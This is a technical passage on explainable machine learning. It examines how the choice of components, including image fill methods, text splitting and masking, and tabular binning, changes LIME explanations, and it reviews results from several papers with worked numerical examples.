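With inpainting, the coefficient therefore measures how much a region adds to what its surroundings already suggest. If a network relies on a car's wheels, and the inpainting model uses the rest of the car to fill in a new wheel, the hidden wheel looks unimportant. Snow surrounded by snow is filled in as snow, just as it is with mean colour. In some settings, though, this comparison is what the user wants. The ecological monitoring paper mentions medical studies that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A coefficient based on that replacement would compare diseased tissue with healthy tissue, which is far easier to interpret than a comparison with grey.

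### Changing the model instead of the picture

Vision transformers can leave the gap empty. Each image patch carries a label with its position, so the network can run on an incomplete set of patches. When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed related to the subject of the image and didn't drift towards puzzles. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction faster than removing patches in random order, as it should. The explanation also no longer depends on a fill colour, because nothing fills the gap. But dropping patches requires access to the inside of the model, which isn't available with a black box, and the components have to follow the patch grid. Black squares can still mislead a transformer that receives them as part of the picture. Sridhar and colleagues show one that detects a brain tumour in a scan but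 switches to "healthy" when black covers irrelevant areas and leaves the tumour in view.

Retraining is another option. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, the deletion test could again distinguish the network's own explanation from a random one. But the retrained network is a different model, and it may have learned to use different evidence from the original.

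Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs much less computation than retraining. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only its raw class scores, multiplying them by a matrix and adding a constant to each. They choose the matrix and constants so that the prediction for a partly covered input matches the original prediction for the uncovered one, ideally with a separate correction for each share of covered area. In their tests on medical images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. On brain scans, the regions that LIME ranked highest after the correction were also better at preserving the original prediction on their own.

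The method has a weakness in its target. If a mask covers the whole tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the correction still learns to restore "tumour". The measure of bias has the same flaw, because it compares how often each class occurs before and after covering:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \,\log \frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

Here p_c is the share of ordinary inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p′_c is the share after covering. Suppose half of the scans show a tumour and the masks completely hide half of those tumours. A perfect model would then call 75% of the covered scans healthy instead of 50%, and would score 0.13 when it should score zero. Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift towards "healthy" persists when the masks avoid the centre of the scan, where tumours are most likely, so hidden tumours do not explain all of it. But a correction that reduces this measure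 to zero could also remove some of the change in output that LIME needs to find the tumour.

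## How does the choice of text units change an explanation?

For text, the rule that splits a string into components takes the place of segmentation. By default, the public package treats each distinct word as one component, so if "good" appears ten times in a review, switching it off deletes all ten copies. The proximity weight counts only missing components, so it rates a text without those ten copies as just as close to the original as a text missing a single rare word.

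### One component for every copy of a word

This default suits a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. Such a model can't distinguish the first "good" from the last, so an explanation doesn't need to separate them. A model that uses context can treat them differently. In "The fine was huge but the food was fine," for example, the first "fine" might lower the probability of a positive review by 0.2 and the second might raise it by 0.2. The default would then give "fine" a coefficient of 0, the sum of the two effects, and the word would look irrelevant.

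The package's `bow` option, short for "bag of words", is on by default. With it off, each position is a separate component, and the two copies of "fine" get −0.2 and +0.2. The comments in the code on uithub advise switching it off only if the classifier uses word order. Most current language models do, so the default is probably wrong for them.

Turning the option off also makes the code replace each removed word with the made-up word "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it. The two settings therefore differ in both their components and how they remove words. Setting the placeholder to an empty string restores deletion, so that only the components differ.

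Treating each occurrence of a word as a separate component does not always improve an explanation. Suppose a filter flags any message containing "refund", and the word occurs twice in a message. If LIME treats both occurrences as one component, that component gets a coefficient of 1. If it treats them as two components, each gets about 0.5, although deleting either occurrence alone doesn't change the filter's output.

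The splitting rule cuts at apostrophes, so "can't" becomes "can" and "t". By default, this "t" is the same component as the "t" in "isn't" and "won't", so removing it damages every such negation in the text. Matching is also case-sensitive, so "Not" at the start of a sentence and "not" later on are different components.

### "not bad" as one component

Users can replace the splitting rule with a function of their own, which may return "not bad" as a single component. In the earlier example, "not bad film", the black box f gives 0.8 for the full sentence and 0.5 when both "not" and "bad" are missing, and "film" has no effect. With two components there are only four masks, and the coefficient of the phrase is

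$$\beta_{\text{not bad}} = 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$$

The constant is 0.5 and "film" gets 0. The surrogate now matches f on all four masks, so the proximity weights no longer affect the result.

| | Separate words, equal weights | "not bad" as one component |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | "not" 0.25, "bad" 0.05 | "not bad" 0.30 |
| Surrogate for the full sentence (f gives 0.8) | 0.575 | 0.8 |
| Error at each mask | 0.225 | 0 |
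| What a reader learns | "not" helps the prediction and "bad" barely matters | The phrase raises the prediction by 0.3 |
| What the explanation leaves out | The effect of "bad" depends on "not" | The effect of either word without the other |

Treating the phrase as one unit gives the more useful explanation here, but it fits perfectly partly because the test is easier. LIME no longer queries "bad film" or "not film", for which f gives 0.1 and 0.3. A model that didn't account for negation and simply added 0.1 for "not" and 0.2 for "bad" would get the same phrase-level explanation. Querying "bad film" and "not film" would distinguish the two models.

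### What Mardaoui and Garreau proved

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the limits that the coefficients approach under the default text sampler. They left out the ridge penalty and the step that selects components. Their black boxes receive a text as a TF-IDF vector, which has one number per word in the vocabulary:

$$\phi_j = \frac{m_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2 v_k^2}}, \qquad v_j = \log\frac{N+1}{N_j+1} + 1$$

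Here m_j is how often word j occurs in the text, N is the number of documents in the collection, and N_j is how many of them contain the word. The value is high for a word that is frequent in this text but rare elsewhere.

Suppose the model outputs 1 if a particular word is present and 0 otherwise. That word then gets a coefficient of exactly 1 and all others get 0. If the model requires p different words together, the result depends on the bandwidth and the number of distinct words. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, the formulas reduce to

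$$\beta_j \approx \frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

for each required word, while the others get values close to 0. The coefficients fall with p because the sampler leaves p given words in place in only about 1/(p+1) of the samples. The image sampler leaves them all in place much less often.

| Words or regions the model needs together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each, text sampler | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
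| Coefficient of each, image sampler | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.002 |

Splitting a clue into many pieces therefore does less damage in text than in images.

Mardaoui and Garreau tested their formulas on Yelp reviews, running LIME 100 times per review with 5,000 samples each. One model returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, the coefficients were close to the predicted values. These three words had clearly larger coefficients than the rest, with "food" highest. The wide-bandwidth formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two.

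They count this as a meaningful explanation, and LIME found the right words. But deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, because "food" is enough on its own and so are the other two words together. A reader who expects the prediction to fall by 0.7 when "food" is deleted would be wrong.

For a linear model with weight λ_j on the TF-IDF value of word j, the wide-bandwidth result is

$$\beta_j \approx 1.36\, \lambda_j\, \phi_j$$

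The factor is greater than 1 because deleting words shrinks the denominator of the TF-IDF formula, which raises the values of the remaining words by about 22% on average. Even a linear model's output is therefore not quite a weighted sum of the mask. The ranking of the words is still right, but each coefficient overstates the effect of deleting that one word by roughly a third. The approximation assumes that no single word dominates the text. Under that assumption, a word that occurs three times gets about three times the coefficient it would get if it occurred once.

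This formula also fitted the experiments well at the default bandwidth, but less well at 0.05. With only 50 samples, the coefficients varied widely between runs. In another example, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the sign of a coefficient can depend on the bandwidth, which few users change.

Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove that LIME ignores words that the model doesn't use. LIME doesn't always ignore them, as the false coefficient of "film" under the text sampler shows. But for models that test for the presence of words, the error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of distinct words.

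All these black boxes ignore word order, so the default components match what the models use. The results are good evidence that LIME ranks words sensibly for such models, but they don't show that it does so for a model that treats "not bad" as a unit.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting

Deleting a word leaves no gap, so the words on either side become adjacent and may form a new phrase. The table shows what a model receives when "bad" is turned off in "not bad film".

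| Method | What the model receives | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "not film" | "not" now applies to "film" |
| Placeholder word | "not UNKWORDZ film" | The model has never seen the word |
| Mask token | "not", a special symbol for a hidden word, "film" | Only some models learned what the symbol means |
| Generated word | For example, "not great film" | The new word brings its own evidence |

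For a TF-IDF model, the first two rows are equivalent. Its vocabulary is fixed, so an unknown word has no effect on the output, as *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) points out. A language model usually splits an unknown word into fragments from its vocabulary, and those fragments may affect the output.

Software packages use different methods. ferret, a Python library that wraps LIME, masks tokens by default. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* switches the bag-of-words option off, so its wrapper uses the placeholder. The text tools in SHAP, a library for Shapley values, let the user choose the mask token. Two people who report "LIME with default settings" may therefore have sent different texts to the same model.

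*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the text instead of deleting words from it. For each mask, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, keeps the words that are on and replaces the others. It tries to preserve the black box's original label in half of the 20 samples and to change it in the other half. The black boxes were BERT-base classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability. On 150 texts, 50 per task, the researchers measured how well each explanation ranked the words that human annotators had marked as important. A random ranking scores 0.5 on this measure.

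LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on sentiment and 0.598 on acceptability, which the paper reports as 34% and 135% better than LIME, so LIME must have scored about 0.51 and 0.25. A score of 0.25 is far below chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.75, better than the new method. One possible cause is that the public code explains class 1 unless the user asks for another, while the acceptability test used only sentences from class 0. The same mistake would reverse the sign for half of the sentiment examples and pull their average towards 0.5. This is a guess, but the comparison is weak evidence against deletion until someone explains the low score.

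The samples meant to change the label may also bias the explanation. The language model chooses replacements based on its own predictions of which words matter, so the explanation may partly reflect those predictions instead of the classifier's. That could improve agreement with human annotators without making the explanation more faithful.

In an earlier and simpler test, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) filled gaps in the text with words chosen by BERT and saw no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string (*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*).

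### Larger units for long prompts

Removing whole sentences avoids part of the problem, because the remaining text is usually still grammatical. Using sentences also reduces the number of components. Suppose a prompt has 400 words in 20 sentences, with phrases of about five words, and LIME uses ten queries per component.

| Component | Number | Queries | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token (the piece of text a language model processes) | Over 400 | Over 4,000 | Fragments of words are hard to read |
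| Word position | 400 | 4,000 | Splits negations and names |
| Phrase | 80 | 800 | Needs a parser, which can make mistakes |
| Sentence | 20 | 200 | Can't show which part of the sentence matters |

Computation matters more here than for a small classifier, because the model may have to write a whole answer for every query. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences and deletes whole sentences. A 24-sentence prompt has almost 17 million possible masks, so LIME still has to sample them.

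### Turning an answer into a number

LIME can only fit numbers, and a language model returns text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call a function that converts one into the other a scalarizer. If the model reveals its probabilities, the user can keep the original answer fixed and measure how likely the model is to produce it from the altered prompt:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

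Here x is the altered prompt, and y₁ to y_ℓ are the tokens of the original answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is −0.16. If removing a sentence lowers the first probability to 0.3, the score falls to −0.71, so the sentence supports the answer.

Many commercial models return only text. The user then has to have the model write a new answer for each mask and score its similarity to the original, for example by comparing embeddings. "The loan is approved" and "The loan is not approved" share most of their words, so a crude similarity score could be high even though the decisions are opposite. If the model samples its answers at random, the same mask can produce different scores, which adds noise.

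The choice of scalarizer, the function that turns the model's output into a number, changes the explanation even when the components stay the same. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared component rankings from two text-based scores, BERTScore and one that uses a summarization model. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.75 for summaries by one model and 0.83 for question answering by another. Rankings based on the model's own probabilities differed clearly from both. These probabilities gave the most reliable rankings across several tests, and BERTScore came closest to them, so they recommend using the probabilities where they are available.

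To avoid many expensive queries, *RoPE-LIME* (2026) queries the closed model once, then uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that answer is under each altered prompt. The coefficients therefore describe the smaller model, and they apply to the closed model only if missing text affects both models in the same way. A user could check this by sending a few of the altered prompts to the closed model too.

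### From sentences down to words

MExGen, a system by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, first scores whole sentences, then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and runs the explanation again. For summaries, it divides at most three sentences, into phrases of up to ten tokens. In the prompt of 20 sentences, dividing three of them into five phrases each gives 32 components, so the two rounds take 520 queries instead of 4,000.

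Its version of LIME, C-LIME, draws ten samples per component and never switches off more than three components at once. This keeps the altered prompts close to the original, which the default samplers often fail to do. The researchers tested it on 100 examples from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, and 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They deleted up to 20% of the tokens and measured how much the score for the original answer fell. Higher values are better, but only values in the same row are comparable.

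| Data and model | PartitionSHAP | One component at a time | Local Shapley values | C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 10.7 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 9.7 | 13.2 | 14.7 | 13.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.4 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

PartitionSHAP forms its own clusters of tokens, while the other three methods use MExGen's sentences, phrases and words. With DistilBart, even removing one component at a time beats PartitionSHAP easily, so the choice of units probably accounts for much of the gain. With Flan-UL2, that method does worse than PartitionSHAP, and the sampling seems to matter more. In a separate comparison on XSUM, C-LIME also beats an ordinary version of LIME that uses the same units, so that gain must come from the sampling and the fit.

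The evidence that people want the extra detail is weaker. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 56% preferred explanations with several levels and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Contrary to the automated tests, participants also rated BERTScore explanations as more faithful than those based on the model's probabilities, but they had no direct way to check which text the model had used.

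Starting with sentences can also hide evidence completely. Suppose a report gives the same date in four sentences, and the model needs any one of them to answer a question. C-LIME removes at most three components at a time, so the date is present in every sample and all four sentences get a coefficient of 0. These coefficients give MExGen no basis for dividing the sentences further. LIME would find the date with its default word components, because removing a word deletes all four copies at once.

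## How do the bins for tabular data change an explanation?

LIME turns each number in a table row into a range, such as "age between 28 and 37", by comparing it with other rows. The components therefore come partly from outside the row, whereas a region of a photograph or a word of a review is part of the input itself. Both the borders of a range and the meaning of switching that component off depend on the other rows.

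### The default sampler

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public LIME package handles numerical columns. The package needs a table of reference data, usually the training set, though the user can supply any other table.

1. Cut each column at its quartiles, so that each of the four bins holds a quarter of the reference rows. Record the mean and standard deviation of the values in each bin.
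2. For every sample and every column, draw one of the four bins, each equally likely.
3. Draw a number inside that bin from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with the bin's mean and standard deviation that stops at the bin's borders.
4. Write 1 in the mask if the drawn bin is the one that contains the explained input's value, and 0 if it is any other.

The queries and the weighted fit then follow as for images and text.

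The fourth step collapses the other three bins into a single "off" state, so the surrogate cannot distinguish very low values from very high ones. Each component is also on in only a quarter of the samples, compared with half for a superpixel.

The proximity weight depends only on m, the number of columns in which the sample lies outside the input's own bin:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{m}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = \sqrt{0.75\,d}$$

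Here d is the number of columns and ν is the default bandwidth that Garreau and von Luxburg give. With this bandwidth, even a sample that lies outside the input's bin in every column gets a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51. (The LIME documentation gives a slightly narrower bandwidth, 0.75√d, which makes that weight 0.41.) With ten columns, only about one sample in a million shares all ten bins with the input. A default explanation of a table row is therefore hardly local, since it compares the input's ranges with the rest of the table.

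The user can also turn off binning. LIME then draws each number from a normal distribution over the whole column and gives the surrogate the numbers instead of zeros and ones. Each coefficient becomes a slope, the change in the prediction per standard deviation of the column, instead of a comparison between one range and the others.

### One straight line, several coefficients

For example, LIME can explain the black box f(x) = x at the input 4.5, using data with a single column whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 8. With one column, the fitted coefficient is the mean output in the input's bin minus the mean output in the other bins.

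| Equal bins | Own bin | Mean in own bin | Mean in the other bins | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.67 to 5.33 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | 5 | 3.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 to 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.96 | 0.44 |

The model's slope is 1 in every row. Each coefficient correctly compares one range with the rest. With three bins, the output in the middle third is no higher than the average of the other two thirds, so the coefficient there is 0. But these bins will mislead a user, who will see the 0 and conclude that the column doesn't matter, although it is the only one the model uses.

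With very fine bins, the coefficient approaches 0.5, which is the input minus the column's mean. For a linear model, this is also the Shapley value. But finer bins make the coefficient noisier, because fewer samples fall in the input's own bin (about 500 of 5,000 with ten bins).

A small change to the input can change the explanation a lot or not at all. With four bins, the coefficient is −4, −1.33, 1.33 or 4, depending on which bin contains the input. Moving the input from 3.9 to 4.1 flips the coefficient's sign, while moving it from 4.1 to 5.9 leaves the coefficient unchanged.

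The reference data matter just as much. If the user supplies a table whose values run evenly from 0 to 16, the input's quartile becomes 4 to 8, with a mean of 6, and the other three bins average 8.67. The coefficient changes from 1.33 to −2.67 because the input's value, 4.5, is above average in the first table and below average in the second. The explanation shows only the range and the coefficient, not how the value compares with the average.

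Drawing the numbers at random also adds sampling noise that images and text don't have, because the output varies between samples with the same mask, even when the model is linear. In the four-bin example with 5,000 samples, the standard error is about 0.045, which is small next to 1.33. In a real table, the random draws in all the other columns add to it.

### What Garreau and von Luxburg proved

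The two researchers derived limits of the same kind as those for images. For p bins per column and a very wide bandwidth, the coefficient of column j is

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{own bin in column } j] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

This equals the mean for the instance's own bin minus the mean for the other bins, with both means now taken over random values in all the other columns. With two bins, the formula is the same as for superpixels.

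Like the theorem for images, this one assumes a bounded model and no ridge penalty. It covers only numerical columns and requires the input to lie within the range of the reference data. In 100 runs with 5,000 samples each, Garreau and von Luxburg could not distinguish the results with the default penalty of 1 from those with no penalty. The coefficients shrank noticeably only when they raised the penalty to 1,000.

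For a linear model with weight λ_j on column j, the limit is

$$\beta_j = \lambda_j \cdot \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b=1}^{p}\bigl(\tilde\mu_{j,\text{own}} - \tilde\mu_{j,b}\bigr)$$

where μ̃ is the mean of the values that LIME draws in a bin. The coefficient is proportional to the model's own weight, and neither the other columns nor the bandwidth affect it. These are good properties. But the multiplier depends entirely on the bins, and when the input's bin is in the middle it can be zero, whatever the weight. To demonstrate this, the researchers explained a linear model of ten columns, each with values spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins per column, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five, all ten were close to zero. Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a flaw, since a change of binning should not erase a column that the model uses.

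If a bounded model ignores a column, that column's coefficient is exactly zero in the limit, even if the model is nonlinear. This is because the tabular sampler draws every column independently, so an unused column is unrelated to the output. The text sampler doesn't guarantee this, as the false coefficient of "film" showed. In a test on a dataset of wines, a model that ignored the last six columns got coefficients of zero for them, apart from noise.

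The input also affects the limits only through the bins its values fall into. On the same wine data, the researchers drew a second input at random from the same bins as the first, and the two explanations were indistinguishable. If the model's output varies within those bins, one surrogate can't match it everywhere. Inputs with nearly equal values can have very different explanations if a bin border separates them. The researchers suggest this may account for some of the instability that earlier work reported.

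The bandwidth matters for models that are not linear, and on the wine data one coefficient changed sign as it varied. To see how this can happen, suppose a model uses two columns. When a sample matches the bin of the row being explained in the first column, the output rises by 0.6 if the second column also matches and falls by 0.4 if it doesn't. With four bins and equal weights, the second column matches a quarter of the time, so the first column's coefficient is 0.25 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = −0.15. A narrower bandwidth gives more weight to samples that match in the second column. At the default bandwidth for two columns, about 1.22, the coefficient is −0.08. It is zero at 0.85 and positive below that.

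In their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg found that some bandwidths made an important column disappear from the explanation, even for a linear model. That version of LIME measured proximity by the distance between the actual numbers. The effect does not occur for linear models with the package's default weights. The later paper recommends a large bandwidth and considers the default adequate. A large bandwidth avoids the unstable region but makes the explanation even less local.

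### Thresholds and decision trees

Decision trees and forests are among the most common models for tables, and their outputs jump at thresholds. The quartile borders don't depend on where those thresholds are. Suppose a model returns 1 if x is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and the column again runs from 0 to 8 with four bins. In the bin from 4 to 6, half of the drawn values are above the threshold, so the mean output is 0.5. The mean across the other three bins is 0.33. The coefficient is therefore 0.17 both for an input of 4.5, where the model returns 0, and for an input of 5.5, where it returns 1. Two bins split at 5 would have given coefficients of −1 and 1.

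A tree that uses several columns divides the table into boxes and gives each box one output, so Garreau and von Luxburg worked out the coefficients for a single box. For example, a model might use two columns with four bins each and return 1 in exactly one of the 16 cells. With equal weights, the coefficients are as follows.

| Where the input lies | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 0.25 | 0.25 |
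| In the box's range in the first column only | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Outside the box's range in both | −0.08 | −0.08 |

For an input in the second row of the table, the model returns 0 whatever the first column's value, as long as the second column doesn't change. Yet the first column's coefficient is as large as for an input inside the box. The default weights make it only slightly smaller, 0.23 compared with 0.32 inside the box. The proximity weight depends on how many columns have different bins, not how far apart the values are, so an input three bins away from the box is treated as being as close to it as an input in the next bin.

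Garreau and von Luxburg observed this with a tree trained on a function with a single bump. Two inputs far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, still got a high coefficient for the column in which they lined up with the bump. They consider such coefficients misleading and suggest computing the weights from the actual values. They expect the problem to be less visible in tables with many columns, where inputs rarely line up with a box.

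In such tables, though, another effect grows stronger. If a rule requires s columns to be in their own quartiles, LIME gives each column a coefficient of 1/4^(s−1), because the other s−1 columns are rarely all in range.

| Components the model needs together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of each, table with quartiles | 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.016 |
| Coefficient of each, image | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

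If a lending model rejects applicants only when four features all fall within particular ranges, LIME would therefore give each of those ranges almost no weight, even when explaining the rejection of an applicant who falls in all four.

### What the "off" state hides

With three columns and four bins each, there are 64 cells but only 8 masks. Sokol and Flach point out that giving many cells the same mask can waste the effort of choosing good bins. One of their illustrations has four cells in a row, with the input in the second. The first cell belongs to one class and the last two to the other. These three cells all get the same mask, so the surrogate can't show that moving left leads to one class and moving right leads to the other.

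They conclude that cutting a column into more than three bins is not necessarily useful, since the borders that matter most are the two around the input. This is true of the mask, but the other borders still affect which values LIME draws for the "off" state. Using three bins doesn't solve the problem either, since three equal bins gave the coefficient of 0 in the earlier example. Their suggestion to limit the range that counts as "off" is more promising. Comparing the bin from 4 to 6 only with the next bin up gives 5 − 7 = −2, and comparing it only with the next bin down gives 5 − 3 = 2. The reader can tell from either number which way the model slopes, provided the explanation names both ranges.

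The "off" state averages over the bins it contains, so the coefficient also depends on how many samples fall in each of those bins. Sokol and Flach derive this for two columns from the least-squares solution, but one column is enough to show it. Let f(x) = x again, with three equal bins and the input in the middle one. The mean is 1.33 in the low bin and 6.67 in the high bin.

| Share of "off" samples from the low bin | Mean of the "off" samples | Coefficient |
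|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.33 | −1.33 |
| 50% | 4 | 0 |
| 75% | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Each row uses the same model, input and bin borders. Quartile bins each hold an equal share of the reference data. With other bins, according to Garreau and von Luxburg, LIME draws each bin as often as it occurs in the reference data, so reference data with many low values and few high ones shifts the coefficient upwards. Anyone who controls the reference data or the sample can also cause this shift deliberately. Sokol and Flach describe two ways of binning the same data that produce the same explanation once the cells contain suitable numbers of points.

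They write that samples outside the input's range in every column can affect only the surrogate's constant, but these samples can also affect the coefficients in LIME. LIME's surrogate has a constant, so its coefficients are differences from the "off" samples, which include these. The coefficients would be unaffected if the surrogate had no constant.

### Bins that follow the model

Sokol and Flach recommend class-aware bins, whose borders follow changes in the model's output instead of the distribution of the data. They also recommend computing the bins separately for the area around each input. They compare using one set of bins for every row to segmenting one photograph and applying the same superpixels to unrelated ones.

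Decision trees are a natural way to find such borders, because a tree splits the data wherever doing so makes the resulting groups most uniform. Sokol and Flach compared trees with quartiles on four datasets: two classification tasks (wines and breast tumours) and two regression tasks (Boston house prices and the progression of diabetes). They scored each division by how mixed the target values were within its cells. For regression, the score of a cell H is the variance of its values,

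$$\mathcal{L}(H) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{y \in H}(y - \bar{y})^2$$

and they averaged the scores with more weight for fuller cells, so lower is better. They did this for whole datasets and for neighbourhoods around each row, which included all rows within 30% of the largest distance in the data.

Trees needed far fewer cells than quartiles to reach a given score. The next table shows, for the two regression datasets, how many leaves (final groups) a tree needed to beat the score of the quartile cells before those cells are reduced to zeros and ones.

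| Data | Quartile cells in use, whole dataset | Leaves needed | Quartile cells in use, neighbourhood | Leaves needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 441 | 80 | 337 | 64 |
| Diabetes | 428 | 224 | 245 | 112 |

Reducing the quartile cells to zeros and ones cannot improve their score, because merging cells never lowers the average variance inside them. The comparison after that step therefore favours trees at least as much as before.

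This is solid evidence that trees describe a dataset more compactly, but weaker evidence that they improve explanations. The score is nearly the same quantity that a tree minimises in training, and Sokol and Flach computed it on the trees' training data. The two regression datasets have only 506 and 442 rows, so most of the quartile cells contain a single row and are perfectly uniform for that reason alone. The experiment also used the true labels instead of a black box's outputs. Sokol and Flach argue that this does not affect its validity, but a model's output can be much smoother than the labels, which would change the best borders. They also did not test whether the resulting explanations are more accurate.

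They found no class-aware binning in the research literature on explanations, though the LIME package's optional entropy-based bins come close. These use a small decision tree to split each column according to the labels that the user supplies. If those labels are the model's predictions, the borders fall where the model's output changes, at least where it changes with one column at a time. In the threshold example, such a tree would put the border at 5.

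A full tree over all columns also changes the form of the explanation. Its leaves are combinations of ranges, such as "income below 30,000 and debt above 10,000", so the user reads a rule with an average output instead of one coefficient per column. This solves the problem of the rule with four ranges if the tree finds that rule, but it doesn't directly show how much income mattered.

### Columns that depend on each other

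Columns in real tables are often related. Large houses have many rooms, and older people tend to have more years of work experience. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the sampler loses these relationships because it draws each column separately.

The share of unrealistic samples grows quickly with the number of correlated columns. If two columns always fall in the same quartile, real rows occupy only 4 of the 16 combinations of quartiles, and three quarters of the samples land in the other 12. With three such columns, 94% of the samples match no real row's combination. The training data contains no tiny house with nine rooms, so the model's output for one depends on how it happens to extrapolate. This resembles the problem with half-covered photographs, except that nobody looks at the tabular samples and notices that they are odd.

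Sampling realistic rows instead, for instance from the data, creates a different problem. Suppose there are two columns, both running from 0 to 8, and f returns the value of the first and ignores the second. Suppose also that each sampled row falls in the same third of both columns, so there are only three kinds of sample, but the explained row is an exception, in the middle third of the first column and the top third of the second.

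| Third of the sampled row | First column in own bin | Second column in own bin | Mean output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Middle | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| High | 0 | 1 | 6.67 |

Least squares fits these means exactly, with a constant of 1.33 and coefficients of 2.67 for the first column and 5.33 for the second. The second column gets the larger coefficient even though the model doesn't use it, because it indicates which of the first column's "off" bins the sample came from. The default sampler would give 0 for both columns, which is right for the second but misleading for the first. The guarantee that unused columns get zero therefore depends on the same independent draws that produce the impossible rows.

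The better sampler depends on the question. Independent draws are safer for checking whether a model uses a protected characteristic at all, since realistic draws can assign credit to columns that are merely correlated with those the model uses. But independent draws also produce impossible rows, which can distort an explanation of how the model treats the kind of people who actually apply.

### How far from the input to sample

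In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested whether LIME finds the columns that matter near an input or those that matter across the whole table. They generated data with eight columns and used a known decision tree to divide it into six regions. In each region, a separate linear rule based on three columns determined the label. They trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model on the data, chose one input from each region, and ran LIME 100 times on each input, recording the three columns it selected.

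LIME tended to select the columns that the tree used to divide the data, not those that determined the label within the region. For the random forest, this was especially clear in three of the six regions. When the researchers reduced the sampling distribution to a tenth of its width for one input, LIME mostly selected the three locally relevant columns. A column that had mattered only for the division dropped out with the random forest but kept some influence with the boosted model.

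The result supports the idea that the sampling width determines what LIME explains, but the evidence for the remedy comes from only one input. The description of the data must also be incomplete. As described, the inputs are between 0 and 1, the relevant coefficients are 1, and the label is 1 whenever the weighted sum of the inputs is not negative, so every label would be 1.

Zhang and colleagues describe a sampler that draws from a normal distribution around the input, which corresponds to LIME without bins and with samples centred on the explained row. With bins, the user can't zoom in by sampling closer to the input. As with images, a narrower bandwidth only reweights the samples already drawn, and it can't distinguish between values within a bin. The user has to make the bins narrower instead. Zooming in without bins also has a limit, at least for trees and forests. If the samples are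 so close together that none crosses a threshold, the output never changes and every coefficient is zero.

The same paper applies LIME to COMPAS, a commercial program that scored how likely criminal defendants were to reoffend. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the program, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and ran LIME 50 times on each of two people it rated high risk. The same five columns ranked highest in every run: juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. The researchers consider these explanations trustworthy because they agree between runs and between the two people.

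Agreement between explanations from repeated runs only rules out sampling noise, and a very wide neighbourhood would also make explanations agree between people. In the synthetic test, LIME repeatedly selected the same globally important columns for inputs where other columns mattered more. The COMPAS result is therefore a good reason to suspect that the imitation model uses race somewhere, as the researchers say in calling for further investigation, but it does not establish that race affected these two scores. A direct check would be to change only the race entry in each person's record and query the model again.

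## Can LIME's own fit reveal badly chosen components?

LIME reports a score for how closely the surrogate matches the black box. Badly chosen components sometimes lower this score, but not always, because LIME computes it on samples made by switching those same components on and off. The score can't reflect anything that stays the same across those samples.

### What the score measures

The score is a weighted R², a standard measure of how much of the variation in a set of outputs a model accounts for:

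$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i\,(f_i - \bar f)^2}$$

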